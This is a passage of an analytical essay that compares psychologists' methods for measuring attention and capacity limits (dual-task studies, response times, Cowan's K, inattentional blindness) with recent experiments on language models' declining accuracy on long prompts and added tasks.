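Many psychologists describe limits of this kind in terms of *resources*. Navon and Gopher's *On the Economy of the Human Processing System* (1977) compares a person doing two tasks with a farmer dividing land, labour and fertiliser between corn and rice. The harvest also depends on soil and climate, which the farmer can't change. Similarly, someone counting hens and roosters in a barnyard can decide how much effort to put in but can't change the light.

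In 1975, Norman and Bobrow distinguished *resource-limited* performance, which would improve with more resources, from *data-limited* performance, which would not because it is limited by the quality of the information. A poor score on a blurred picture may be data-limited, in which case it is not evidence of a shortage of attention.

The distinction also makes good results harder to interpret. If a person reads a blurred sign just as well while adding numbers, reading the sign might still use resources but reach its data limit with only some of them. Similarly, if a task is so easy that people always get it right, their accuracy can stay the same even when a second task takes resources away from it.

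*Dual-task* experiments test for a shortage of resources by comparing how well people do two tasks together with how well they do each alone. In *Severe processing capacity limits for sub-lexical features of letter strings*, Campbell, Oppenheimer and White (2024) flashed two strings of letters for 17 milliseconds, one above the other, and soon covered both with meaningless characters. In some blocks a cue told participants in advance which string to judge, and in others they had to judge both. They judged whether a string contained a vowel or, in another experiment, whether it was pronounceable.

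Campbell and colleagues used each person's accuracy with a single string to calculate what three models predicted for two. Suppose someone scores 0.80 on either string alone, where guessing gives 0.50. If she can process both strings fully, she should still score 0.80 on each. If she divides a fixed number of samples equally between them, each score should fall to about 0.72. If she has time to process only one and picks each equally often, she will guess half the time, so her scores should average 0.65.

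In both experiments, accuracy almost exactly matched the prediction of the model in which people have time for only one string. It differed from the closest prediction of the sharing model by an average of 0.08 to 0.09. The result held when the researchers counted only the first answer on each trial, so it is unlikely that participants forgot one string while reporting the other. In earlier studies with the same kind of design, people who judged the colour of the letters instead of the words' meaning lost much less accuracy, so judging two things at once was not enough to produce the large loss.

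Experiments with response times point to a limit at a later stage. Pashler's review, *Dual-task interference in simple tasks* (1994), covers studies in which people respond separately to two signals in quick succession. For example, they might have to press a key when a tone sounds and then name a letter. The sooner the letter follows the tone, the longer people take to name it.

Suppose a person has to press a key in response to a tone and name a letter that appears 50 milliseconds after it. Each task takes 100 milliseconds for perceiving the signal, 150 for choosing a response and 100 for carrying it out, and she can choose only one response at a time. She has perceived the letter by 150 milliseconds after the tone, but she is busy choosing the key press until 250, so naming the letter takes 450 milliseconds instead of 350. If blurring the letter makes it 50 milliseconds slower to perceive,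 naming it still takes 450, because she would have been waiting anyway. If choosing the name takes 50 milliseconds longer, the full 50 is added to the total. Researchers can therefore locate a bottleneck by testing which delays lengthen the response time.

Pashler concluded that the bottleneck includes choosing an action and probably retrieving information from memory. Perception, preparation and timing can impose other limits. He thought these findings challenged widely accepted ideas about attentional resources.

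Navon and Gopher had already doubted that the mind has a single capacity. They proposed several mechanisms, each with its own capacity, so that two tasks interfere only to the extent that they need the same mechanisms. This helps to explain why some pairs of tasks conflict and others don't, but it makes the theory hard to test. Researchers can attribute interference to a shared resource, and a lack of interference to separate resources or to one of the tasks being data-limited. In 1984 Navon himself asked whether resources were a "theoretical soup stone", after the folk tale in which a stone gets the credit for a soup made from other ingredients. To be testable, a resource theory has to specify in advance which tasks share a resource and how much the sharing will reduce accuracy, as the sharing model that Campbell and colleagues rejected did.

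### What response times can establish

Psychologists have often used response times to infer whether people process items *serially*, one after another, or *in parallel*, all at once. *Distinguishing between parallel and serial processing in visual attention from neurobiological data* sets out the basic serial prediction. If each item takes 40 milliseconds to check, every added item should delay a "no" answer by 40 milliseconds, because the searcher has to check them all. It should delay a "yes" answer by only 20 milliseconds on average, because the searcher can stop after finding the target. In 1966 Sternberg found that the time people took to search a short memorised list rose in a straight line with the list's length. Many psychologists came to treat such lines as a sign of serial processing.

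Townsend explains that parallel processing can take longer with more items, even when each item proceeds at full speed, so longer response times don't show that people process items one at a time. If people have to finish every item before responding, they have to wait for the slowest, and the slowest of eight usually takes longer than the slowest of two. A parallel process with limited capacity can even produce the same straight-line increase in response time as a serial one.

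Suppose, for example, that an item processed alone takes 100 milliseconds on average, and that its chance of finishing at any moment doesn't depend on how long it has been running. If eight items run in parallel and share a fixed total capacity equally, each runs at one eighth of its normal speed. The chance that one of the eight finishes at any moment is then the same as for a single item at full speed, so the first finishes after an average of 100 milliseconds. If the remaining seven share the capacity it frees, the next finishes after another 100 milliseconds on average, and the same holds for each later item.

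| Number of items | Serial | Parallel, unlimited capacity | Parallel, fixed capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 ms | 100 ms | 100 ms |
| 2 | 200 ms | 150 ms | 200 ms |
| 4 | 400 ms | 208 ms | 400 ms |
| 8 | 800 ms | 272 ms | 800 ms |

In this example, the serial and fixed-capacity systems have the same distribution of finishing times, so collecting more trials would not distinguish them. Townsend concludes that a straight rising line mainly indicates limited capacity. A flat line is more informative because it can be strong evidence of parallel processing.

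Researchers can also distinguish serial from parallel processing if they can slow two parts of a task separately. Suppose each part takes 300 milliseconds and the researcher can add 100 milliseconds to either. In a serial system, the total rises from 600 to 700 milliseconds with one delay and to 800 with both. In a parallel system that has to finish both parts, the total rises from 300 to 400 milliseconds with one delay and stays at 400 with both, because the delays overlap. The method works only if each change affects only the part it is meant to slow. Townsend recommends combining several methods because each depends on such assumptions.

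Researchers can also measure capacity without first deciding whether processing is serial or parallel. Townsend and Eidels (2011), in *Workload capacity spaces*, describe a pilot who must pull up on seeing a red light or hearing a beep. Sometimes both signals come together, and either is enough to justify the response. Let S(t) be the share of responses not yet made at time t, and let H(t) = −ln S(t). The *capacity coefficient* compares performance with both signals, A and B, to performance with each alone:

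C(t) = H_AB(t) / [H_A(t) + H_B(t)]

The benchmark is a system with two independent channels that run as fast together as alone. In such a system, there is no response by time t only if neither channel has finished, so S_AB equals S_A multiplied by S_B. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, which makes C equal to 1. A value below 1 means limited capacity, while a value above 1 means that people do better with two signals than two independent channels would.

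Suppose that, at a given time, half of the responses have yet to occur when either signal appears alone, so S_A = S_B = 0.5. With unlimited capacity, a quarter would remain when both signals appear. If the observed share is 0.35, then C is 1.05 divided by 1.39, or about 0.76, so capacity is limited. The pilot still responds sooner with two signals than with one, since 65 percent of the responses have occurred instead of 50. Neither an improvement nor a decline in performance is enough to show whether capacity is limited.

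The formula depends on the task. If the pilot had to check both signals before acting, even a system with unlimited capacity would take longer to respond to two signals than to one, so Townsend and Eidels use a different coefficient for that case. Both coefficients measure how efficiency changes as the workload grows, but a low value doesn't identify the cause. The two channels might share resources, take turns or interfere with each other. In information theory, "capacity" instead means a rate in bits per second, and in memory research it usually means a number of items.

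### Counting items in memory

Psychologists often estimate that number with a *change detection* task. A person sees several coloured squares, which then vanish, and has to say whether a square shown a moment later is the same as before. The usual measure, Cowan's K, treats "same" as the "yes" answer and multiplies the number of items N by the difference between the hit rate and the false-alarm rate:

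K = N(H − FA)

With six squares, an H of 0.8 and an FA of 0.2, K is 6 × 0.6, or 3.6 items.

The formula rests on a particular model of memory, in which the person remembers K of the N squares perfectly and knows nothing about the others. If the test square is one she remembers, she answers correctly. If it isn't, she guesses "same" with some probability g:

H = K/N + (1 − K/N)g

FA = (1 − K/N)g

Subtracting one from the other removes the guesses and leaves K/N, the share of squares she remembers. In the example, she remembers 60 percent and guesses "same" half the time for the rest.

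Wilken and Ma challenged this all-or-none model in 2004. They proposed that people keep a noisy trace of every item, and that the noise grows with the number of items. The limit on memory would then be the quality of what people keep rather than the number of items.

If memories vary in strength, K also depends on how willing a person is to say "same". An H of 0.8 and an FA of 0.2 correspond to a d′ of about 1.68. If the same person becomes more cautious and her FA falls to 0.05 while d′ stays the same, H falls to about 0.52 and K to 2.8. She appears to remember almost one item fewer, although only her criterion has changed.

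Williams, Robinson and colleagues tested this with displays of eight colours in *You Cannot “Count” How Many Items People Remember in Visual Working Memory*. They gave 50 people the usual instructions. Another 50 received extra advice to answer "same" more often whenever a block contained more misses than false alarms. The median K was 29 percent higher in the group with the extra advice, while the median d′ differed by about 1 percent. Advice about balancing answers is unlikely to have increased the number of colours people could remember.

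The researchers had excluded 41 low-scoring participants under rules set in advance. With everyone included, K was still 16 percent higher in the advised group and d′ 5 percent lower, but the evidence was no longer decisive. Even so, the main result makes K a poor basis for comparing people, or a person with a model, when they may differ in how readily they give one of the two answers.

### Converging operations

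Each of these methods leaves some alternative explanation open. In 1956 Garner, Hake and Eriksen recommended *converging operations*, sets of experiments that together rule out explanations that each experiment alone would leave open.

Moreland, Palmer and Boynton (2021), in *A major role for retrieval and/or comparison in the set-size effects*, showed people two small striped patches, then a blank screen, then two more patches, and asked whether a patch had turned by 90 degrees. People did worse when either patch might change than when a cue showed them in advance which one mattered. The difference could arise in seeing the patches, storing them, retrieving them from memory, comparing them or making the final decision.

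The displays always contained two patches, even when only one mattered. Adding items to a display usually also increases crowding, in which neighbouring objects make each other harder to recognise. *ATLAS* lists further differences between small and large displays, including the visual noise that several items create by appearing together. Moreland and colleagues changed only the cue, so such differences couldn't explain the result.

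In the basic task, accuracy was 5.8 percentage points lower with two relevant patches than with one. The researchers then added a cue after the final display to show which patch to report, so that people had only one decision to make. Accuracy was still 6.9 points lower with two relevant patches, which is evidence against the extra decision as the cause. In the next experiment, the cue came earlier, during the blank interval. People still had to see and store both patches, but they could retrieve and compare just one, and the difference fell to 0.9 points.

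The last experiment gave no cue during the interval, but its final display contained only one patch. People therefore had to keep both patches in memory until the end, whereas the earlier cue could have let them protect the relevant patch and drop the other. Performance still fell by only 1.5 points, so most of the original drop must have arisen in retrieving the patches or comparing them.

None of the four experiments would have been enough to support that conclusion on its own. Even together they don't separate retrieval from comparison, and they compare only one simple pattern with two, so limits on perception or storage might appear with more items. But they show how people can do worse with more items even though they have seen and stored them, which resembles the failure of readout in the KEY1 prompt. Pashler found evidence of a similar limit in a quite different kind of experiment,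 a bottleneck that probably includes memory retrieval.

### Which standards carry over to language models

Psychologists developed these standards for observers who see things briefly, respond at a measurable speed and soon forget. Some of the standards apply directly to language models, and others need changes.

- Compare a decline with what unlimited capacity would produce. This carries over, as long as the researcher allows for changes in the odds of guessing correctly. The formula for noisy readings also assumes independent errors, which researchers would have to check, because similar distractors in a prompt could mislead a model together.
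- Separate sensitivity from the criterion. This carries over directly, since it needs only the rates of hits and false alarms.
- Rule out data limits and tasks that are too easy. This carries over too. An ambiguous sentence or an unreadable image can cause errors in a model with capacity to spare, and a perfect score can hide a cost that a harder version would reveal.
- Keep the material the same and change only what is relevant. An instruction can do the work of the cue, but its position matters. In a transformer that excludes later tokens, an instruction placed after a list can't change the activations at the list's own positions.
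- Compare two tasks together with each one alone. A model writes its answers in order, so the first answer becomes part of the context for the second. Researchers therefore need to vary the order or ask for only one of the two answers.
- Compare items shown together with items shown in turn. This doesn't carry over within a single prompt, because the earlier items stay in the context. Putting the items in separate prompts comes closer, but then someone has to combine the answers.
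- Use several methods whose weaknesses differ. This carries over, and with open models researchers can add interventions on internal activity, which most experiments on people can't include.
- Infer capacity from response times. This doesn't carry over simply. A standard transformer runs through the same layers for an easy token as for a hard one, and the time each token takes depends on the hardware, the software and the length of the context. Some models write out more reasoning before they answer certain questions, but the amount they write partly reflects training, and nobody should put it into the capacity coefficient without first showing that it measures processing effort.

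## Scores that fall with longer inputs or added tasks

The usual argument that a language model has limited attention is based on prompt length. A model answers a question correctly when given only the relevant passage but incorrectly when the passage is surrounded by a hundred pages of other text, and people conclude that its attention must have run out.

Researchers have documented such declines since at least 2023, when Nelson Liu and colleagues reported in *Lost in the Middle* that models used evidence best at the beginning or end of a prompt and worst in the middle. In 2024 Hsieh and colleagues found, using their RULER tests, that models could handle only inputs far shorter than their makers advertised. Modarressi and colleagues' NoLiMa (2025) removed the words that a question usually shares with its evidence, and accuracy then fell faster as inputs grew longer. That year Hong, Troynikov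 and Huber tested 18 leading models and gave the decline its popular name, "context rot".

In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, Yinuo Liu (2026) objects that these studies changed length and content together, so they can't show which one lowered the scores. A longer prompt usually contains more material that resembles the answer, and often more steps to carry out. Psychologists faced the same difficulty with set-size effects, where accuracy can fall as items are added even if the observer's capacity is unlimited.

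### Current models on long inputs

The newest models are very good at finding things in long prompts. OpenAI's MRCR test places several identical requests in one long conversation and asks the model to reproduce the reply to a particular one, such as the third. With eight such requests, GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent on conversations of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 96.3 percent on those of 512,000 to a million, according to OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. The older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 91.5 and 73.8 percent, respectively.

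Scores also depend on what the model has to do with the text. In GraphWalks, the prompt lists the connections in a large network. Agentpedia, a website that summarises Anthropic's report on its models, reports that at a million tokens Claude Mythos 5 scored 97.5 out of 100 when it had to name the points that lead directly to a given point, but 79.4 when it had to follow connections outward from a starting point. The prompts were in the same length range, so length alone can't account for the difference.

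In *LEAPS*, Yen, Mani and colleagues (2026) compare recalling a fact with two harder kinds of task. *State tracking* means working out the result of a long series of changes, such as where a ball ends up after someone swaps cups. *Pattern learning* means predicting something new from many examples, such as a chess player's next move from a record of earlier games. They tested 30 models on prompts of 8,000 to 512,000 tokens. At 512,000 tokens, leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had almost perfect recall, but they often did no better than simple strategies such as guessing when they had to follow cups, count coins moved between piles or keep track of a market's buy and sell orders.

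One would expect state-tracking scores to fall on longer inputs even without a limit on attention. Suppose a model follows each swap correctly with probability 0.999, and a single error makes the final answer wrong. The model will be right about 90 percent of the time after 100 swaps and 37 percent after 1,000, even though its accuracy on each swap stays the same.

Pattern learning is a better test because more examples should make the task easier. Yen and colleagues found that some models improved at moderate lengths, but that performance generally declined in longer prompts. This decline needs an explanation, but the cause need not be a shortage of attention. In one case, GPT-OSS-120B checked two examples, inferred the false rule that the answer was always the last number in a series, and applied it to the question.

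Some state-tracking failures happened because the model reached its output limit. A Qwen model wrote out the cup swaps one by one and reached the limit at swap 817. Raising the reasoning limit from 8,000 to 16,000 tokens sometimes helped, but raising it further generally didn't. Models trained to reason at length often did worse than the models they were built from. Yen and colleagues also told the models not to solve state-tracking tasks with code, so the scores don't measure what the same models could do with ordinary tools.

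Other tests show that models can fail for reasons besides length. According to *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026), several leading models did well on basic tasks at 128,000 tokens, but their scores fell sharply as the tasks were made harder. *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (2026) reports errors in copying sequences that are short by current standards, from 128 to about 4,000 tokens. Accuracy fell as the sequences grew, but it also fell at a fixed length when the sequence contained more repeated stretches, probably because a model that finds its place by matching the last few symbols will find several places that match.

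*General Decision Models* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5.3 and Jev, a model that chooses from a fixed set of answers, still did worst when the supporting sentence was near the middle of prompts of 4,000 to 16,000 tokens. On another benchmark, LongBench, Jev's accuracy was 93.5 percent on inputs of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens and 74.5 percent on inputs of around 20,000 tokens. The LongBench result is weaker evidence about the effect of length because the short and long inputs belong to different questions, which may not be equally hard.

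### When the model can recite the evidence

A model might do worse on long prompts simply because it can't find the relevant passage. Du and colleagues tried to rule this out. They split short problems into evidence and a question, put the evidence at the start of the prompt and the question at the end, and filled the space between them with essays by Paul Graham. In separate runs, they asked the model to recite the evidence and the question before answering, and counted a recitation as correct only if every token matched.

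They tested two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on four kinds of problem. One was adding three of 50 listed variables, and the other three came from standard benchmarks of school maths (GSM8K), multiple-choice questions (MMLU) and programming (HumanEval). The table gives Llama's results with 30,000 tokens of filler. Each change is in percentage points from the short-prompt score in the same set of runs.

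| Task | Accuracy, short prompt | Change with essays | Change with whitespace | Change with masked filler | Exact recitation with essays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding variables | 96.0% | −85.0 | −48.0 | −50.0 | 83.0% |
| School maths | 87.8% | −12.3 | −7.0 | −19.6 | 89.0% |
| Multiple choice | 63.2% | −24.2 | −20.2 | −21.1 | 97.0% |
| Programming | 57.3% | −47.6 | −31.7 | −50.0 | 89.2% |

Du and colleagues summarise the losses as 13.9% to 85%, by which they mean percentage points. Some losses with essays were smaller than 13.9 points, including all of Llama's in school maths. Where accuracy fell by 85 points, exact recitation also fell by 17, so retrieval wasn't perfect in that case.

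The multiple-choice result is the most convincing. With long prompts, Llama recited the evidence exactly for 970 of 1,000 questions, as many as with short prompts, but its accuracy fell from 63.2 to 39.0 percent, a net loss of 242 correct answers. Recitation failed on only 30 questions, so there were at least 212 for which the model could recite the evidence word for word but lost an answer it had got right with short prompts.

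The instruction to recite came after the evidence, so it couldn't change the activations at the evidence's positions. Those activations held the same information in both kinds of run, which supports the claim that the evidence was also available in the runs without recitation. This doesn't show that the model retrieved the evidence when it answered directly. It may have been able to copy the passage when told to, but not used it properly when asked only for an option number.

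The score for adding variables fell by as much as 85 points partly because each answer needs three values. If the model finds each value independently with probability p and makes no arithmetic mistakes, it gets the sum right with probability p³. A fall from 96 to 11 percent then means that p fell from about 0.99 to 0.48, which is a smaller decline but still a large one. To test a capacity claim more directly, researchers could keep all 50 variables and the filler and ask for one, two or three values. This would change how much information the model needs at once while keeping the prompt almost the same length.

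Du and colleagues then replaced the essays with whitespace to try to remove distraction, but accuracy still fell by 7 to 48 points at 30,000 tokens across both models. To check whether the distance between evidence and question was responsible, they moved the evidence next to the question and put the whitespace before both. Accuracy still fell by as much as 20 points for Llama and 17 for Mistral.

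Finally, they *masked* the filler, so that the model could give it no attention weight. The model could then draw only on the evidence, the question and its own answer so far. But attention scores also depend on how far apart two tokens are, and the masked tokens still counted towards that distance. With 30,000 masked tokens, accuracy fell by 7.9 to 50 points. Du and colleagues conclude that input length alone can hurt performance, even without distraction or a failure of retrieval.

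Scores for larger commercial models of the time generally fell less when whitespace was added. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 summed the variables perfectly at every length, and Gemini improved at school maths. The exception was a Claude model, whose multiple-choice score fell from 82.2 to 14.6 percent. Guessing among four options would give about 25 percent, so forgetting the evidence does not explain the score well. Refusals or answers in the wrong format could explain it more easily.

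The researchers also improved scores by having the model recite the evidence, then giving it a new, short prompt containing the recitation and the question. With 26,250 tokens of essays in the original prompt, this raised Mistral's score in school maths from 35.5 to 66.7 percent. The model could therefore extract enough of the evidence to solve many more of the problems, and the original failure was not due to a lack of mathematical ability.

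### Competition for attention weight

Liu offers a different explanation, based on the way softmax makes tokens compete for a head's attention weight. Suppose the evidence has a score of 5 and there are 1,000 filler tokens with a score of −3. The exponential of 5 is 148.4, and the exponential of −3 is 0.0498, so the weight on the evidence is

148.4 / (148.4 + 1,000 × 0.0498) ≈ 0.75

Now add four rivals that also score 5:

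148.4 / (5 × 148.4 + 1,000 × 0.0498) ≈ 0.19

Each rival takes as much weight as 2,981 filler tokens, so it would take almost 12,000 extra filler tokens to lower the weight on the evidence as much as four rivals do. Length still matters in this example. With 32,000 filler tokens and no rivals, the weight on the evidence would be only about 0.09. If the filler tokens scored −7 instead of −3, it would be 0.84. Whether length or competition matters more in practice therefore depends on the scores a model gives to irrelevant text, which the formula doesn't specify.

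Liu tested this by hiding a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" at a random place in a prompt and asking for the river's code. The main experiments used five open models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. Prompts of equal length contained either neutral filler (random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence) or *competing* statements, which gave codes for nouns drawn at random from a list of 51. In another condition, Liu masked the filler as Du and colleagues had done.

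With neutral filler, Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy stayed between 96 and 100 percent at lengths up to 32,000 tokens. Three other models showed no real decline up to 4,000 tokens, while OLMo-2-1B fell to 91 percent at 2,048. Competing statements reduced Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy to between 11 and 21 percent at 8,000 to 32,000 tokens.

On each trial, Liu also measured how much attention weight the evidence received from the eight heads that had given it the most weight in a short prompt. In prompts of 512 to 2,048 tokens, the logarithm of this weight explained 35 to 58 percent of the variance in the drop in the right code's probability, while the logarithm of prompt length explained 2 to 8 percent. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the drop stayed near zero until the weight fell to about 0.35, then grew steeply.

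These results show that a prompt's content can matter far more than its length. They are weaker evidence that models failed because they had too little attention to give. Some of the competing statements gave another code for the same noun, and as Liu describes the prompts, nothing marked which code was right. If the text gives two codes for the river, a model that reads it perfectly still has to guess which one the researcher wants.

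Liu measures loss as ln(p_short / p_long), where p_short and p_long are the probabilities the model gives the right code in the short and long prompts. If the model has no way to choose between the right code and n rivals, its best strategy is to give all n + 1 codes equal probability. Assuming it was almost certain of the right code in the short prompt, this ambiguity would cause an expected loss of ln(n + 1).

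| Rival codes for the same noun | Loss from ambiguity alone | Loss of Qwen2.5-1.5B at 2,048 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 1.37 |
| 2 | 1.10 | 2.24 |
| 3 | 1.39 | 2.48 |
| 4 | 1.61 | 2.71 |
| 5 | 1.79 | 3.26 |

Ambiguity alone accounts for much of the loss in these prompts. At 32,768 tokens, the prompts had an average of 50.5 rival codes, which would give any reader a loss of about 3.9 nats. The model's median loss was 4.76. The remainder could arise if the model puts a high probability on one code, such as the most recent, instead of spreading its probability evenly.

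Psychologists would call much of this failure data-limited, meaning that it comes from limits in the input rather than in processing resources. Having several codes for the river also affects how to interpret the attention weights, because a head that treated them all alike would give each one less weight as their number grew. Tests that repeatedly update one key and ask for its latest value avoid ambiguity about the answer, since the instructions determine which value is right.

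Statements about other nouns are a fairer test of competition because they leave the right answer unambiguous. When these were the only competing statements in a prompt, accuracy was 97 to 100 percent and the average loss was between 0.02 and 0.34 nats. Attention weight on the evidence explained 2 to 10 percent of the variance. These results cover only prompts of up to 2,048 tokens, because every longer competing prompt contained at least one rival code for the same noun. They contrast with the KEY1 experiment, in which a single assignment to a different label was enough to make a slightly larger Qwen model fail. The labels KEY1 and KEY2 may be easier to confuse than two different nouns, but neither experiment tests this.

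Liu acknowledges that the link between attention weight and loss is predictive, not causal, since the study did not intervene on the attention weights. The comparison with length is also uneven, because length took only three values over most of the trials, and a predictor that varies little usually explains little. Attention weight was still the better predictor at 8,000 to 32,000 tokens, where it explained about a third of the variance in two models and length explained only 2 or 3 percent. Liu measured attention on only one artificial retrieval task.

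### Is masked text a fair control for length?

Liu's masking experiment is a more direct reply to Du and colleagues. At 32,000 tokens, masking the random numbers reduced Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy by 46 points, while leaving the same numbers visible did not reduce it. The prompt was equally long in both cases, so length can't have caused the drop. Liu suggests that the masked gap itself is the cause, because in training the text between distant tokens is visible, and no passage is followed by 30,000 masked positions.

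Liu also repeated the masking experiment on 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, using two different models, and accuracy fell by 11 to 18 points at 30,000 masked tokens. The effect Du and colleagues reported is therefore real, but it is still uncertain whether length or an unfamiliar gap causes it.

Whitespace is also a poor control, at least for one model. Qwen2.5-1.5B answered 59.1 percent of the multiple-choice questions correctly without filler and 57.5 percent with 4,096 tokens of neutral text. It scored 53.9 percent when the filler was masked, but only 36.0 percent with visible whitespace. Since the whitespace and the neutral text were equally long, the 21.5-point difference between them must come from something about the whitespace. Thousands of consecutive blanks may carry little information, but they are unusual input for a model.

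Length may still do harm when a model has to reason. Du and colleagues' essays were ordinary visible text, and adding 7,500 tokens of them lowered Llama's multiple-choice score by 21.4 points. Liu didn't test visible filler on those questions beyond 4,096 tokens. The essays might have misled the model in a way that random words wouldn't, or reasoning might suffer from length in a way that looking up a code doesn't. Running Du and colleagues' tasks with several kinds of visible neutral text at 30,000 tokens would help separate these explanations.

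### Adding a second task

Researchers can also make a prompt more demanding by adding a second task. In *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models*, Emura and Sugawara (2026) adapted psychologists' dual-task experiments by alternating the words of a sentence with the parts of a sum, as in "The 2 cocktail + blended 3 =".

Some of the sentences described implausible events. People under heavy mental load are more likely to read "The cocktail blended the bartender" as if the bartender had done the blending, because they rely more on what usually happens and less on grammar. Emura and Sugawara wanted to know whether an extra task would push models in the same direction. They gave each model the sentence in three conditions:

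- *Single*: the sentence contained no sums, and the model answered a yes-or-no question about it.
- *Noisy*: the sentence contained sums, but the model only had to answer the question.
- *Dual*: the sentence contained sums, and the model had to solve them before answering the question.

The researchers measured how much better a model did on plausible than on implausible sentences, and whether that gap was larger in the dual condition. In a small experiment with people, the gap was 0.064 in the dual condition and 0.035 in the noisy one, so solving the sums widened it by 0.029. The researchers recruited 33 people but kept data from only 14, too few for a statistical test.

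GPT-4o, o3-mini and o4-mini tended to show a larger gap in the dual condition than in the other two conditions, in four of the six sentence types that remained after screening. Emura and Sugawara conclude that the extra task used up limited resources, which made these models rely more on plausibility. The other four models (GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3.3 and Gemma-3) generally did worse when the sentence contained sums, whether or not they had to solve them, so the jumbled text was enough to explain their decline.

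The noisy condition is a good control for the input, because it keeps the sums and changes only whether the model has to solve them, but it doesn't control for what the model writes. In the dual condition the model solves the sums first, so its context also contains the results when it answers the question. The results add text between the sentence and the answer, including more numbers unrelated to the bartender. The models made the most errors with 30-digit sums, which are harder to solve but also take more tokens to write out.

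The study also lacks a condition in which the models solve the sums alone, so we can't tell how much adding the sentence lowered their accuracy on the sums. Emura and Sugawara discarded trials with a wrong sum to make sure the models weren't skipping the arithmetic. This was sensible, but it removed the trials where any trade-off between the tasks would be easiest to see. Unlike Campbell and colleagues in their experiment with two strings of letters, Emura and Sugawara didn't calculate how accurate the models should be under different kinds of limit, so they can't tell whether the tasks drew on a shared resource or one task interfered with the other.

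Response bias explains only part of the result. In the dual condition, the three models that showed the effect made more new errors on implausible sentences when the right answer was "no", which suggests some leaning towards "yes". But their larger gap appeared with both kinds of question, which a leaning towards plausible meanings would produce and a general preference for "yes" wouldn't. The models might recover the grammar equally well in every condition but give it less weight against what usually happens, which would be a change in how they decide rather than a loss of capacity.

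The effect was also small in o3-mini and o4-mini, but both models stayed close to 100 percent correct, so the size of the effect is weak evidence of how much capacity they had left.

Researchers could test the resource explanation by putting the solved sums in the prompt and asking only the comprehension question. If the gap between plausible and implausible sentences grew just as much, the added text alone would be enough to explain the change.

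## Failures to mention what is present

People also call a model inattentive when its answer contains no errors but omits something important. *Agon* (2026), which describes an automated research system, gives an example from robotics. A trained controller never touched its target object in 1,280 attempts, yet every attempt was recorded as a normal completion. *Agon* calls this "anomaly blindness" and concludes that the system doesn't notice such things. The main evidence is that the system reported nothing wrong, but it could also have had the information and not treated it as something to report.

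Psychologists have long made the same inference about people.

### The gorilla film

*Inattentional blindness* is the failure to report something unexpected and clearly visible while concentrating on something else. In the best-known example, *Gorillas in our midst*, Simons and Chabris (1999) analysed the answers of 192 people who had watched a 75-second basketball film and silently counted one team's passes. In some versions a woman in a gorilla suit was on screen for five seconds, and in others a taller woman with an open umbrella walked through. Afterwards the viewers wrote down their counts and answered up to four questions, starting with whether they had noticed anything unusual and ending with whether they had seen a gorilla (or a woman with an umbrella) walk across the screen.

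Overall, 46 percent missed the event. Only one person who said "no" to the first question said "yes" to a later one.

People noticed more often when they kept one count (64 percent) than when they kept separate counts of bounced and thrown passes (45 percent). The gorilla suit was black, and 58 percent of those watching the team in black noticed it, compared with 27 percent of those watching the team in white. A general reluctance to say "yes" wouldn't explain the effect of shirt colour, so the task probably changed how people processed the gorilla as well as what they said about it.

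Experts miss things too. In 2013 Drew, Võ and Wolfe put a picture of a gorilla the size of a matchbook into a chest scan and asked radiologists to search for lung nodules. Of the radiologists, 83 percent did not report the gorilla, although many had looked straight at it. *Inattentional blindness in medicine*, a 2024 review, found five papers on the effect in radiology. Some of the unexpected objects in these papers were clinically important, such as a large breast mass.

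The usual interpretation is that people in these experiments don't see the unexpected object. A rival view, *inattentional amnesia*, is that they see it and immediately forget it. Simons and Chabris doubt the rival view because people were no more likely to report the unexpected person in earlier experiments that stopped the film while that person was still on screen. In one of these, Neisser and Rooney immediately showed people the woman with the umbrella beside a boy holding a soda can and asked which they had seen. After a correction for guessing, only 30 percent had noticed her.

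### What people know after saying "no"

"Did you notice anything unusual?" is a yes-or-no question, so the answer depends on a person's criterion for saying "yes" as well as on what she saw. Someone might say "no" because she isn't sure, because she doubts that what she saw counts as unusual, or because she fears the experimenters will think she neglected her task. Nartker, Firestone and colleagues tested this possibility in *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* (2025), which reports five experiments with more than 25,000 people. After the usual question, they asked everyone to guess a feature of the unexpected object. In three of the experiments, some people were shown no unexpected object but answered the same questions.

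In the first experiment, people judged which arm of a cross was longer after seeing it for 200 milliseconds. On the fourth trial, a red line appeared with the cross, near the left or right edge of the display. Of 374 people, 107 said they had noticed nothing unusual. The researchers then told them about the line and asked which side it had been on, and 63.6 percent of the 107 chose correctly, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing.

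After a small statistical correction, these people chose "left" about 73 percent of the time when the line was on the left and 46 percent of the time when it was on the right. The z values of these rates differ by 0.71. Dividing that difference by √2, because choosing between two places is easier than judging one, gives a sensitivity (d′) of 0.51.

Each person gave only one answer about an unexpected object, because the object would no longer be unexpected a second time. Nartker and colleagues therefore pooled the answers and treated them as coming from a single "super subject". The pooled result can't show how knowledge was spread within the group. If 27 percent of those who said "no" knew the side and the rest guessed, the score would be the same as if everyone had a faint idea.

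In the third experiment, people reported how confident they were in saying "no". The 204 who were highly confident still located the line better than chance, with a d′ of 0.34, or about 60 percent correct. So the effect doesn't come only from people who nearly said "yes". But the 601 people at the next level of confidence had a d′ of only 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero, and it isn't obvious why they did worse. Confidence is also hard to interpret, because someone who saw the line and thought it unremarkable could say "no" with complete certainty.

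In the fifth experiment, people counted how often white squares bounced off the edges of a rectangle while an orange or green shape crossed it for five seconds. When the shape appeared, 71 percent said they had noticed something. When it didn't, 7.2 percent said so, which the same small correction raises to 7.3 percent. These are the hit and false-alarm rates:

d′ = z(0.71) − z(0.073) = 0.55 − (−1.45) ≈ 2.0

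c = −½[z(0.71) + z(0.073)] = −½[0.55 + (−1.45)] = 0.45

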